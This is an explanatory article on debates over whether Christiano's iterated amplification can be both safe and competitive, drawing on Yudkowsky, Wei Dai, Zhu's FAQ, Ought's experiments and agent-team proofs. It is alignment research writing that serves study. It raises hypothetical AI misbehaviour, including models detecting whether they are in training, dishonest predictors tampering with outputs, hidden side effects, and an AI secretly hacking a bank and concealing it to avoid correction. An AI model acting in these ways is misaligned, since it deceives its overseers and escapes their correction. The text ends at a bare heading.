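# Can iterated amplification stay competitive? The doubts of Yudkowsky, MIRI and critics on LessWrong

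## What is iterated amplification, and why must it be competitive?

Iterated amplification is a method for training powerful AI systems to try to do what their operators want, a goal known as AI alignment. Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, developed it around 2017, first at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at OpenAI. People supervise the training of a new model with the help of many copies of an older, weaker model they already trust, and the new model then helps them train the next. Christiano hoped that systems built this way could be safe and also nearly as capable and cheap as anything a less careful developer could build. Several people who shared his worries about AI doubted that one method could achieve both. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Others wrote on LessWrong,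 a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk.

Iterated amplification is meant to address a shortage of good teachers for AI models. Christiano gives two examples in *Scalable AI control*, published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. A model that learns to drive by copying a human driver will also copy the human's delay of some hundreds of milliseconds before braking, however good the learning algorithm becomes. A model that learns to plan parties from a user's ratings does well until it plans better than the user can judge. After that, the ratings train it to make plans that look good to the user but may not be good. Iterated amplification tries to overcome both limits by making the teacher stronger as the student improves.

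### The loop

Call the current model A[n]. One round goes as follows.

1. A human takes a question too hard for A[n], splits it into parts, gives the parts to copies of A[n] and combines their answers. This is amplification. The group is much slower than a single copy but can answer harder questions.
2. Developers train a new model, A[n+1], to do quickly and alone what the group does slowly. This is distillation.
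3. The human starts again, with copies of A[n+1] as helpers.

Suppose the question is whether a city should replace a bus route with a tram. One copy estimates passenger numbers, another collects the costs of similar lines, others look for objections, and the human weighs the results. The work might take an hour and hundreds of calls to the model. After training on many such cases, A[n+1] answers such questions in seconds, and the human can give it the whole tram question as one part of a regional transport plan.

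*Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides with the same title as the essay, lists what has to go right. The expert must be able to train an agent weaker than the expert. The human, the agent and extra thinking time must together outperform the agent alone, and must stay aligned. If amplification adds an amount *a* to ability and imperfect copying loses an amount *d*, each round gains *a* − *d*, so ability grows only while *a* is larger than *d*.

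The argument for safety also rests on that gap. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, LessWrong contributor Alex Zhu (2018) describes the process as two steps forward and one step back: A[n+1] is stronger than A[n] but much weaker than the amplified group that trains it. The group can therefore act as overseer and judge the new model's behaviour. Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the overseer makes them rarely and at random, and heavily penalises any sign of subversion. Training starts with imitation, but most of it rewards the model for answers the overseer approves of, including answers about its own reasoning. Separate red teams search for inputs that would provoke bad behaviour.

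The loop has to preserve corrigibility from round to round, meaning a disposition to help the operators, keep them in control and accept correction. Zhu concedes that a long chain of delegation would distort a detailed picture of what people value. But a corrigible model asks when it is unsure, and Christiano's intuition was that it would also want to become more corrigible, so errors would shrink over the rounds.

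Zhu's FAQ is sympathetic to Christiano's proposal. Christiano had serious errors in earlier drafts corrected, then endorsed the published version as "a reasonable representation of his views", though he might have put many small points differently. The FAQ is therefore good evidence of what he was proposing in 2018, but much weaker evidence that the proposal would work.

The usual analogy for iterated amplification is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to master Go without human games. Its neural network suggests promising moves in a position. A search then explores many continuations of those moves and picks one, which is generally better than the network's first guess but takes far more computation to find. Training adjusts the network to predict the move the search picked. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. The search corresponds to amplification,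 and training the network corresponds to distillation.

The AlphaGo Zero analogy explains how ability could grow, but little else. The rules of Go give every game an impartial score, but nothing comparable exists for a regional transport plan. Zhu treats it as a common misconception that Christiano's agenda is just AlphaGo Zero applied to assistants, because that description leaves out inspecting the model's reasoning and searching for rare failures. These steps are meant to keep the system aligned, but they also add overhead.

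### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

Christiano used an idealisation called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", to ask how far the loop could go in principle. In its weak form, a person, whom Zhu calls Hugh, answers a question with the help of a machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end, so questions pass down a tree of Hughs and answers come back up.

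In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. HCH is the fixed point of that procedure, the M for which M = Amp(M). If developers train M purely to imitate Amp(M), M approaches HCH, but only in the limit of unlimited data, model size and training time.

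The strong form adds two things. The copies can send each other messages directly, and they can read and write a shared memory. With these, the group can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can. By 2018 Christiano meant the strong form whenever he wrote "HCH", while most readers, Zhu noted, still understood the weak one. An objection to what a tree of isolated question-answerers can do may therefore miss the version that Christiano was defending. (Whether either form could match an expert with years of experience is a separate dispute.)

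The trained model need not reason like HCH. According to Zhu, distilled models are general reinforcement-learning agents, meaning systems that learn by trial and reward, and nothing forces them to think in a tree structure. The nearest thing to HCH in the loop is the amplified group at work, and even there Zhu suggests picturing a corrigible assistant at each node instead of a human. HCH is supposed to *approve* of how the trained model thinks, but Zhu admitted to being confused about what that approval means and what it implies for the model's abilities. Hubinger's analysis partly explains the confusion. When developers train a model to win the overseer's approval instead of imitating the overseer, the limit is generally no longer HCH but a tree in which humans alternate with models, each trying to please the level that judges it. Guarantees about such a tree are much harder to obtain.

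### How close is close enough?

Avoiding a dangerous AI is easy if one is willing to give up enough; as Christiano once remarked, one can build a spreadsheet instead. The goal in his slides is therefore an aligned AI that is nearly as efficient as a "benchmark" AI, meaning whatever system people would build without regard to alignment, and that stays so as the underlying techniques improve. Without one, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned systems gain influence. Dealing with those systems is then a legal and political problem, whose difficulty depends on how close the aligned version came to the benchmark. Regulation could restrain reckless developers within one country, but a country that slows its own AI industry for safety risks losing ground to one that does not.

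Zhu's FAQ describes a hopeful scenario in which two countries are in an AI arms race and neither will limit the power of its systems. Both build AI by Christiano's method, keep control of it, and use it to help negotiate a treaty. This outcome depends on neither country gaining much by building uncontrolled AI instead.

It is less clear than people sometimes suggest how small the gap must be. A comment beneath Zhu's FAQ puts Christiano's target at "at least 90%" of the efficiency of competing unaligned systems and cites *Scalable AI control*, but that number is in neither the slides nor Arbital's copy of the essay. The phrase in the slides is "nearly as efficient". The essay defines the goal as minimising the gap between how well AI can serve our values and how well it can serve other values. Its example of a great result is a technique that makes future systems 1% harder to deploy. In February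 2017 Christiano offered a more exact test: the share of resources that goes to alignment should fall toward zero as systems become more powerful. A permanent 10% penalty would fail that test even though it meets the commenter's 90% target.

Christiano presented the strict test as a guide for research, not as the minimum needed to avoid catastrophe. He expected society to be able and willing to accept some competitive disadvantage for the sake of alignment, though coordination would become harder as the disadvantage grew. He aimed higher because researchers can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but it is very hard to estimate in advance how large an uncompetitive method's disadvantage will be, and tempting to assume it will be tolerable. That seems a good reason to be cautious about one's own proposals. It does not settle whether a method that fails the test is useless,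 and much of the later disagreement is about that question.

### Hubinger's two tests

Hubinger separated two kinds of competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* means that a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could afford the training procedure without losing its lead. *Performance competitiveness* means that the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. The first test is more lenient than Christiano's because it allows the careful developer to start ahead and lose some of that lead.

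Hubinger thought that training by imitative amplification, which would imitate human language and use techniques to learn more from each example, was likely to be competitive for "highly-cognitive" work such as general decision-making, but unlikely to be competitive for fine motor control. The human need not be present for every question, because the model can stand in part of the time. He saw the safety check as the main threat, because if training tends to produce models too opaque for the overseer to inspect, the check may never pass and the project stalls.

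To run on little enough compute, the new model has to compress what the slow group does. Hubinger points out that a model which compresses well could end up stronger than the group it learned to imitate. The compression that makes the method practical may thus reduce the overseer's advantage, on which the case for safety depends.

Hubinger judged that imitative amplification should perform well if people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones, but that it fails if important tasks need flashes of intuition that a tree of people cannot reproduce. Training on approval might do better in both cases, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, and a model could then offer ideas no human would have had. It might also learn to produce ideas that merely sound convincing. People would notice if these failed quickly, but if they took years to fail, the method would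 look more competitive than it is. Hubinger based his assessment on an analysis of designs, without experiments, and left open whether people can always break tasks down in this way.

### Matching unaligned AI or beating it

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, raised the earliest of the doubts about competitiveness. In early 2017, in a discussion of how Christiano and MIRI differed, Dai wrote that Christiano was trying only to match unaligned AI built with the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI was trying to beat it to stop it from improving itself explosively. Dai added that some at MIRI might have chosen the harder goal because they were pessimistic about what would happen if aligned AI only matched unaligned AI.

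Dai thought even Christiano's goal was too optimistic, because an aligned AI needs something complicated at its core, such as a human controller or a procedure for working out human values, while an unaligned one might have a very simple goal. The extra complexity makes the AI more expensive to design, code and maintain, and gives attackers more to target. Every new version also risks losing the alignment. Dai discussed an AI that guards a group of people in a box and takes its instructions from them, and observed that software can copy itself, cross-check the copies and move to safer hardware, but the people can't.

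Dai thought that efficient aligned AIs could almost certainly exist but would take much longer to build, for a host of "messy" reasons. He was therefore not claiming that competitive alignment is impossible. If he was right, Christiano's plan of looking for either a solution or a fundamental obstacle might find neither, and the only handicap would be the extra time and money needed to build aligned AIs.

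*Conversation with Paul Christiano*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that Christiano cares more than MIRI about aligned AI that can compete, while MIRI is more willing to settle for very narrow capabilities. This is compatible with Dai's account, which at first seems to be the reverse, if a narrow system could do one thing decisive enough to stop the competition. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act".

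Yudkowsky published a detailed critique of amplification in May 2018. That summer he added a reply to Zhu's FAQ, in which he doubted that such a complicated scheme would work without falling well behind rivals who didn't take the same care. He continued to argue the wider question in 2022 and afterwards. Zhu also expressed doubts, in comments under the FAQ and in a later post. Even the FAQ gives "Not very close" as its answer to how near the agenda was to completion. It lists four open problems: guaranteeing worst-case behaviour, understanding what goes on inside a trained model, formally defining corrigibility, and amplifying a model without introducing new misalignment. The last includes whether people can safely split up every task they care about.

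## Can many short-lived thinkers match one expert?

Yudkowsky doubted that people could split up every important task. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he illustrated this doubt with an imaginary agent that is smart but knows little mathematics beyond arithmetic. The agent can learn algebra within a day, but it runs for only one day. He asked how any number of copies of this agent could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error surface without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that describes that curvature in full.

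Yudkowsky admitted that Hessian-free optimization was already out of date. He picked it because it has no everyday metaphor. Acceleration gives people some feel for second derivatives, but no similar comparison would let someone without calculus design a system around Hessian-free optimization. The one-day limit came from Christiano's training setup, which needs more recorded examples of people at work than could be collected if each one took a month.

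Yudkowsky thought the group could succeed only by carrying out a program that none of its members understood. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols to produce fluent Chinese replies. The room can order a meal in Chinese, but the person inside cannot make it order the dishes they like. Similarly, he argued, good people who each handle a few symbols cannot tell whether the group is using Hessian-free optimization for good or ill, so their good intentions do not carry over to the group.

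### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that a group of aligned agents is not automatically aligned. But he held that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures", meaning that something in the system selects for results the operators don't want. His plan was to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such pressures, and repeat. If that works, no single agent has to understand the whole system.

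Yudkowsky pointed out that a large group might end up running a search for whatever its members approve of most, which could find ways to manipulate them. Christiano accepted that this would put the project "back to square one". In the comments he named further dangers: people may optimise hard in order to stay competitive, ideas that spread well may crowd out better ones, and a person may sometimes pursue a harmful goal. He thought there were plausible ways to deal with these, but said he was still struggling with them. He therefore described what amplification has to achieve without giving a reason to expect that it will.

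Christiano gave a firmer answer about computation. One commenter argued that a scientist's grasp of a hard problem may be too large to hand over, because each successor would spend a week reading and run out of time before adding anything. Christiano answered that the amplified group is "not intended to be competitive". Developers run only a few nodes of the full tree of helpers at any time, and the trained model stands in for the rest. Splitting tasks clumsily means more rounds of training, but he expected the main limit to be how fast the network learns.

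This is a good reply if the group is merely slow, but the new model has nothing to learn from if the group never reaches the right answer.

### How short is too short?

Yudkowsky feared an outcome that Zhu's FAQ describes as an AI built out of "human transistors". A transistor switches on and off without understanding what the computer is doing. How closely people resemble transistors in this way depends partly on how long each of them has to think.

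A commenter on Yudkowsky's critique tried to work out how little time each thinker could have, using the problem of how to copy a human mind into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could, since a newcomer might need a day or two to absorb the earlier findings and could spend the rest of the week adding to them. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted like transistors in a computer.

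Ten million turns of ten minutes add up to about 190 years, so the group has plenty of labour, but each scientist must catch up before starting work. If that takes a day and a half, a scientist with a week loses about a fifth of the week, and one with ten minutes runs out of time while still catching up.

Christiano hoped to avoid this by splitting up the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory has to satisfy two conditions, one person can keep track of the first and someone else of the second. He claimed that a group can divide up anything people can write down formally, since intuition is only a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach. He also acknowledged that people who only manipulate symbols may fail to notice that the theory they are working with is itself a program pursuing some goal.

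The FAQ gives a similar explanation of how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket. The group's shared memory would hold the knowledge, and the people would act as workers, like ants in a colony. Zhu was unsure how this would work in detail. This arrangement is also very close to the one Yudkowsky objected to.

### Two billion years of thought

Zhu also argued that people have poor intuitions about what very long reflection can achieve. The FAQ takes as its example Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same holds between 140 and 160 and between 120 and 140. A person with an IQ of 120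 could then prove the theorem in

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The rate of 100 to 1 is a guess, and we can't use IQ to improve it, because IQ scores rank people without measuring how much they get done in a year. But the exact rate hardly matters to the argument, since even 1,000 to 1 would give a finite answer of two trillion years. The argument depends on every step in the chain having a finite rate, so that extra time can always make up for lower ability.

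According to the FAQ, Christiano himself believed that chimpanzees could not reason their way to everything, however long they had, but that most humans above some threshold of intelligence could. The chain assumes that an IQ of 120 is above the threshold for every idea the proof requires, which is much of what the sceptics dispute. The 2,000-year figure is based on the observation that people with IQs under 180 made most mathematical progress, but those people had decades to learn from their teachers and predecessors.

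A more serious problem is that the argument concerns one person who remembers two billion years of work. Yudkowsky's agents would need about 730 billion one-day lives to put in the same time, and each would have to learn from its predecessors before adding anything. Zhu's arithmetic is therefore some reason to think that a slow mind can catch up with a fast one, but little evidence about whether a series of short-lived minds can.

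### Checking Ramanujan and being Ramanujan

Even a group that could eventually match an expert would have to keep up with the model it is training. Otherwise the group, as overseer, could miss a flaw in the model's plan that the model knows about. In Christiano's terms, an overseer has *epistemic dominance* over another computation if, for practical purposes, it knows everything that computation knows. An overseer is *ascription universal* if it dominates every computation up to a given size, whatever beliefs one might reasonably ascribe to that computation.

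*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) tests the idea on Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for results that came to him in sudden flashes. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The task is to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Anyone can check that house 204 on a street of 288 works, since each side adds up to 20,706. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction with other fractions nested inside it, that solved every puzzle of this kind. He explained only that he had known at once what form the answer would take.

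Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's roughly 3,900 results, so step-by-step reasoning in words can verify such work. The Ramanujan post expresses doubt that such reasoning could reproduce the intuition behind the results, because no later mathematician has worked as he did. If an AI theorem prover worked as Ramanujan did, HCH would need all of the prover's knowledge.

The post concedes that dominance may not require reproducing the intuition, since an overseer can check a finished proof without it. But a prover like Ramanujan might have good grounds for believing a formula long before anyone could prove it, and an overseer that can only check proofs would lack that knowledge.

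HCH might instead study the prover and work out why its hunches are reliable. Christiano assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of *N*, it could dominate that computation with a budget of *kN*, where *k* is a small fixed number. A commenter on the Ramanujan post questions this. Running a program step by step is much easier than understanding it, and understanding the prover might require new theory about how to judge unproved mathematical statements. The required budget could therefore grow faster than in proportion to *N*. The table compares the budget under Christiano's assumption, with *k* set to 10, to one that grows as the square of *N*.

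| Budget to simulate the computation (*N*) | Budget to dominate it if the cost is 10*N* | Budget to dominate it if the cost is *N*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion billion |

In the first row the overseer needs 100 times the resources that Christiano assumed, and in the last row 100 million times. The square is only an illustration, and the commenter thought the true requirement might grow faster than any power of *N*. Nobody in the exchange had measured it. But if it grows in anything like this way, oversight takes up a growing share of resources as models improve, whereas Christiano wanted alignment's share to shrink toward zero.

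A fallback suggested in another comment is to reject any computation that the overseer cannot understand within its budget. That would be safer, but it might rule out the most capable models. Also, an overseer that understood everything the model was doing would in effect be programming it by hand through many tiny adjustments, and ordinary programming might be quicker.

### Tests on people

Christiano wanted to settle the matter by experiment. In a 2018 comment on Yudkowsky's critique, he predicted that people could learn, with moderate training, to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting like transistors. He expected good demonstrations within "something like 1-2 years". For the hardest tasks, he expected people to work out only some branches of the reasoning in full and to fill in others when a critic challenged them. Two years later, a reader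 asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano reported reasonable progress on easier questions, including some in physics, but said it was much slower than he had hoped. He invited readers to check again in a year and to count a further lack of progress against him.

Zhu's FAQ had pointed to Ought, a research organisation, as a source of evidence on how well people can split up tasks. In late 2018 Ought asked 103 volunteer programmers to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes and then passed notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and none of them fixed a faulty line of code that had probably kept them from the answer. Some participants spent their whole turn reading, and participants made the most progress when the previous person had left a clear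 next step.

The relay was clearly inefficient, but it is weak evidence about what a very large group could do. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Ought estimated that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Most problems therefore got no more effort than a single person might have spent on them. The players were also new to the method, and they worked in a line instead of a tree. Ought moved on to tree-shaped experiments in 2019.

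John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought the result was predictable. In a deliberately one-sided essay in 2022, he argued that companies have every incentive to split up mental work well and still do it badly. For example, a business owner and a lawyer will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law. He accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work successfully, but a method that has to split every task fails if there is even one that people cannot split.

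Wei Dai replied that much of the trouble in companies comes from conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal. He was more receptive to the point that a company has to teach an elaborate procedure to every employee, while developers can teach it once to a model and then copy the model. He agreed that this could make a real difference, but wanted someone to test it.

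### Tests on AI agents

AI agents have since made much larger tests possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent chose one move and saw only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. Agents voted on every move until one answer was three votes ahead, and the system threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

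The voting explains why. Suppose each agent is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative. An answer that must lead by *k* votes is then correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

If each agent errs once in 1,000 moves, a chain without voting will almost certainly fail within several thousand moves. If the errors are independent, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion and gives the whole run a 99.9% chance of success. Voting can therefore stop small mistakes from ruining a long chain, which happened in Ought's relay because of one wrong line of code.

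But Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the winning strategy, because they wanted to test whether agents could carry out a plan rather than find one. The agents were much like transistors running a known program. Voting also helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If *p* is 0.4, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the chance of a correct result to 23%. An insight that occurs to one agent in 1,000 would almost certainly lose the vote.

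Agent teams have also done work that demands expertise. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of its agents had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the example in Zhu's arithmetic, though people had already proved that theorem in the 1990s.

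The classification shows that a group can complete a piece of reasoning too large for any one member to work through alone, but not that the pieces can be small. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news article, the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. That is roughly 40 pages of research mathematics per task, a very different job from moving one disk. The agents also had a plan to follow. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes an initial blueprint that followed the existing proof.

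The project did require some invention. Axiom found 34 places where the published record needed more than minor repairs. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a key claim in a 1986 proof was false. Huxiu credits the repair to a new theorem, proved in collaboration with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. This work goes well beyond carrying out instructions, but human and artificial experts were involved throughout.

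Yudkowsky's agents start with arithmetic and have one day to learn, whereas Axiom's began with a command of advanced mathematics that no human could acquire in a day. Lean also removed most of the need to trust Axiom's agents, because it rejects a faulty proof whatever the intentions of the agent that wrote it. A group planning a city's transport or designing a new AI system has no such checker. A closer test of Yudkowsky's case would use agents that lack the key concepts, give each too little time to learn the whole subject, and set them a problem whose answer no program can verify.

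## What would it cost to make the trained model trustworthy?

Even if a slow group of helpers reaches good answers, developers still have to train a fast model that does the same work and that they can trust as much as the group. Yudkowsky liked one idea in Christiano's proposal, the exact imitation of a good person, because it seemed to solve this problem completely. The imitation would behave well wherever that person would. Yudkowsky thought a few people, including Christiano, were decent enough to be lent "the keys to the universe", but he doubted that anyone would have the resources to build an exact imitation.

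### Exact and loose imitation

Yudkowsky compared the task to imitating Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. He thought it would be harder for a program to imitate Shuusaku so well that a scholar couldn't tell their games apart than to beat him, because the program would have to find the moves he would have made, including the weak ones, rather than just good moves. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

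An AI that imitates a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities as well as its own, so it would probably be smarter than anyone alive. Developers would need this AI, which they don't yet know how to trust, before they could start building a trustworthy one. Meanwhile, other teams could build dangerous AI without first reaching that level of capability.

A looser imitation requires a less powerful AI, but Yudkowsky thought it could quickly lose the guarantee of good behaviour, depending on the kind of error. He would still mostly trust a model that developers somehow knew was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, but not one they knew only to produce output that people couldn't tell from a human's, because that output could contain any harm people can't detect.

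Yudkowsky called the underlying difficulty "X-and-only-X". Suppose X is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run each program an AI writes, count the moves it takes, and reward the AI for programs that take fewer. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals, and no simple score can confirm that a program has no hidden side effects. A careful team has to solve this new research problem first, while a careless team can train on the cube test alone. He thought such difficulties could well add two years to a careful project.

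### Christiano's alternative

Christiano agreed that exact imitation would avoid the problem, but he didn't think it was feasible and planned to use two other safeguards instead.

The first is *informed oversight*, which gives the stronger overseer some access to how the model reached its decision. For example, the model might share part of its network with a second model trained to write explanations. Christiano hoped that if a model had learned how to hide a transmitter in a cube solver, explaining the trick to the overseer would not be much harder than carrying it out.

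The second is training for the worst case, which means finding the rare situations in which a model would do something disastrous before it meets them in use. Christiano considered three methods:

- in adversarial training, the red teams do the searching;
- in verification, developers try to prove that the model behaves acceptably over a whole range of inputs;
- in interpretability research, they look inside the network for the reasoning that would lead to harm.

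A commenter on Zhu's FAQ worried about a model that spends 99% of its thinking on being helpful and 1% on working out whether it is still in training. Christiano answered that developers can give the red team unfair advantages, such as letting it set the model's internal activity directly or win merely by finding an input that makes the model *think* something suspicious. These advantages might make a dangerous input much more likely to turn up in training than in use.

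With both safeguards in place, a poor imitation would make many mistakes, but Christiano aimed for a model that could be "a lot dumber" without being misaligned. He admitted that both safeguards were hard to achieve, and said he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

### A million predictors

In earlier conversations the two had discussed a much more expensive safeguard. Developers would train a million varied models to predict what a person would do, hoping at least one was honest. Where the predictions differed, developers would ask a real person and discard the models that predicted badly. Running a million models takes about a million times as much computation as running one.

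Yudkowsky also worked out how many people's answers the scheme would need. He imagined a dishonest predictor that has to tamper with only one message in a million. To do so, it must shift about a millionth of its probability from messages that people really send to messages they don't. Each comparison with a real person therefore lowers its odds against an honest predictor by about one part in a million, and after *N* comparisons its odds have fallen to

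(1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

of their starting value. A million comparisons reduce the odds by a factor of only 2.7. Seven million reduce them by a factor of about 1,100. Some of the million predictors would get lucky, so Yudkowsky doubled the number to 14 million. Since each comparison requires a person to think for a day, the total is about 38,000 years of human thought. He suspected that each dishonest predictor might need its own 14 million.

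Christiano guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons per dishonest predictor. But he had offered the million predictors as one possible approach that the plan didn't require, and he had since become pessimistic about it.

In the exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano each gave figures for how large a slowdown they could accept. Yudkowsky wanted something "more like 20-1" than a million to one, because he didn't believe a careful project could get a million-to-one advantage over its rivals. Christiano agreed that a million was unacceptable but was stricter, calling even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". The table applies these figures to a job that takes an unconstrained AI one hour.

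| Slowdown | Time for a one-hour job | View in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 hours | Nearly hopeless, according to Christiano |
| 20 times | 20 hours | Roughly tolerable, according to Yudkowsky |
| 1,000,000 times | About 114 years | Unacceptable to both |

The gap between 10 and 20 is not very important. In his reply to Zhu's FAQ that summer, Yudkowsky himself set tenfold extra computing power as the limit for a convincing solution. The much larger disagreement was over whether any version of Christiano's method could stay below such a limit.

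### What an overseer loses by working in small pieces

Oversight can also make some knowledge unusable. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) gave the example of a translator. A fluent translator who reads a whole sentence draws on knowledge from years of practice, most of which they couldn't put into words. If they see only small fragments, they can no longer use much of that knowledge, because they can apply it only to the kind of material they learned from.

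Christiano wanted to keep the pieces small because a short question has much less room than a long document for an argument or trick that manipulates the person reading it. He accepted that this would leave an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common questions, and that the system would lose some abilities.

Dai argued that the overseer would lose, among other things, their sense of what it means to be helpful. Suppose someone asks an assistant to clear their calendar for Friday. A good assistant guesses that this covers meetings but not a hospital appointment, and knows when to check. People do this by relying on a sense of what others usually want, which they can't fully explain, just as a translator can't fully explain their ear for a language. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally, often without noticing that they were ambiguous.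 Giving the overseer larger pieces would preserve this knowledge but bring back the danger of manipulation.

The system might use books, recordings and conversations with people to relearn what it had lost. Dai saw two problems with this. First, it was unclear why anyone would need the impoverished overseer if ordinary machine learning could learn the same things from the same material. Second, learning from people brings back the original difficulty, since long conversations risk manipulating them and short ones leave out what the system needs to know.

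Christiano replied that a system can be incompetent without being incorrigible. Dai had imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a system could probably learn to avoid. The AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hacking *because* it expected the user to correct it. He hoped to start with a core of reasoning free of such scheming and use amplification to rebuild the system's understanding of language and people. Working this carefully would probably require a larger tree of helpers to reach the same ability, but he expected it to add little overhead to the trained model.

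This answers the charge that small pieces make the system disloyal, but not the worry about competitiveness. Until the system relearns how to understand people, it will be less useful than a rival that never lost that knowledge. Christiano called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his own best guess at how amplification could work.

Developers have since mostly accepted the danger to avoid the loss. They train language models on huge numbers of whole documents, so the models learn in very large pieces. The models pick up much unspoken knowledge about language and people, but nobody has first checked that the documents are safe to learn from in Christiano's sense.

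### Can a capable model learn to defer?

Christiano's answer to Dai depends on corrigible reasoning having a core that is simple enough to learn. Zhu's FAQ presents this as one of Christiano's strong intuitions. In his reply to the FAQ, Yudkowsky agreed that such a core probably exists and is simpler than human values as a whole. But he thought that training on human-labelled examples was very unlikely to find it, because deference is unnatural for a capable mind.

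Yudkowsky compared deference to the belief that 51 is a prime number, when it is actually 3 × 17. A brilliant mind could conceivably hold this belief, act on it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and reason perfectly well about everything else. But nearly everything the mind learns about arithmetic counts against the belief. Even if developers labeled thousands of examples of how to behave if 51 were prime, the trained mind would probably drop the belief as it grew more capable. Yudkowsky expected deference to be similarly fragile, since almost any detailed way of thinking and planning leads away from it.

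Yudkowsky also doubted that training gives developers exactly the behaviour they reward. Image classifiers can fail on ordinary-looking pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool them. He expected trained models to have similar "weird squiggles", which a powerful search for ways to achieve a goal would find and exploit.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly asking how well corrigibility learned in one situation carries over to another. Christiano's own plan did not rely on this. Developers would keep training the system on whatever strange inputs it came across. Occasional errors would then be acceptable, except irreversible ones, such as dismantling the process that corrects errors. He hoped to train models to keep well clear of these. He cared about whether people can combine agents without adding new incorrigible aims, and how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly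 on *every* input while still doing its job well.

The second question is about cost, and nobody in the exchange had an estimate. Christiano instead wrote, in the comments on Yudkowsky's critique, that training an AI to be corrigible is more like breeding animals for docility than breeding them to care about some complicated goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with methods they already know.

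Christiano gave more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is like writing an encryption library, in that the work would not grow along with the AI. Programmers have to work hard to get such a library right, but afterwards they can keep up with faster computers just by using longer keys. He took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% sure that alignment was not like this. Their positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests, since Christiano also thought it quite possible that alignment would need continual extra work.

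MIRI has not become more optimistic. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later statement of its position, says corrigibility is especially hard to train into an AI and will get harder as AIs get smarter. If that is right, the cost of alignment rises with capability, the reverse of what happens with the encryption library.

### Imitating words, then training on rewards

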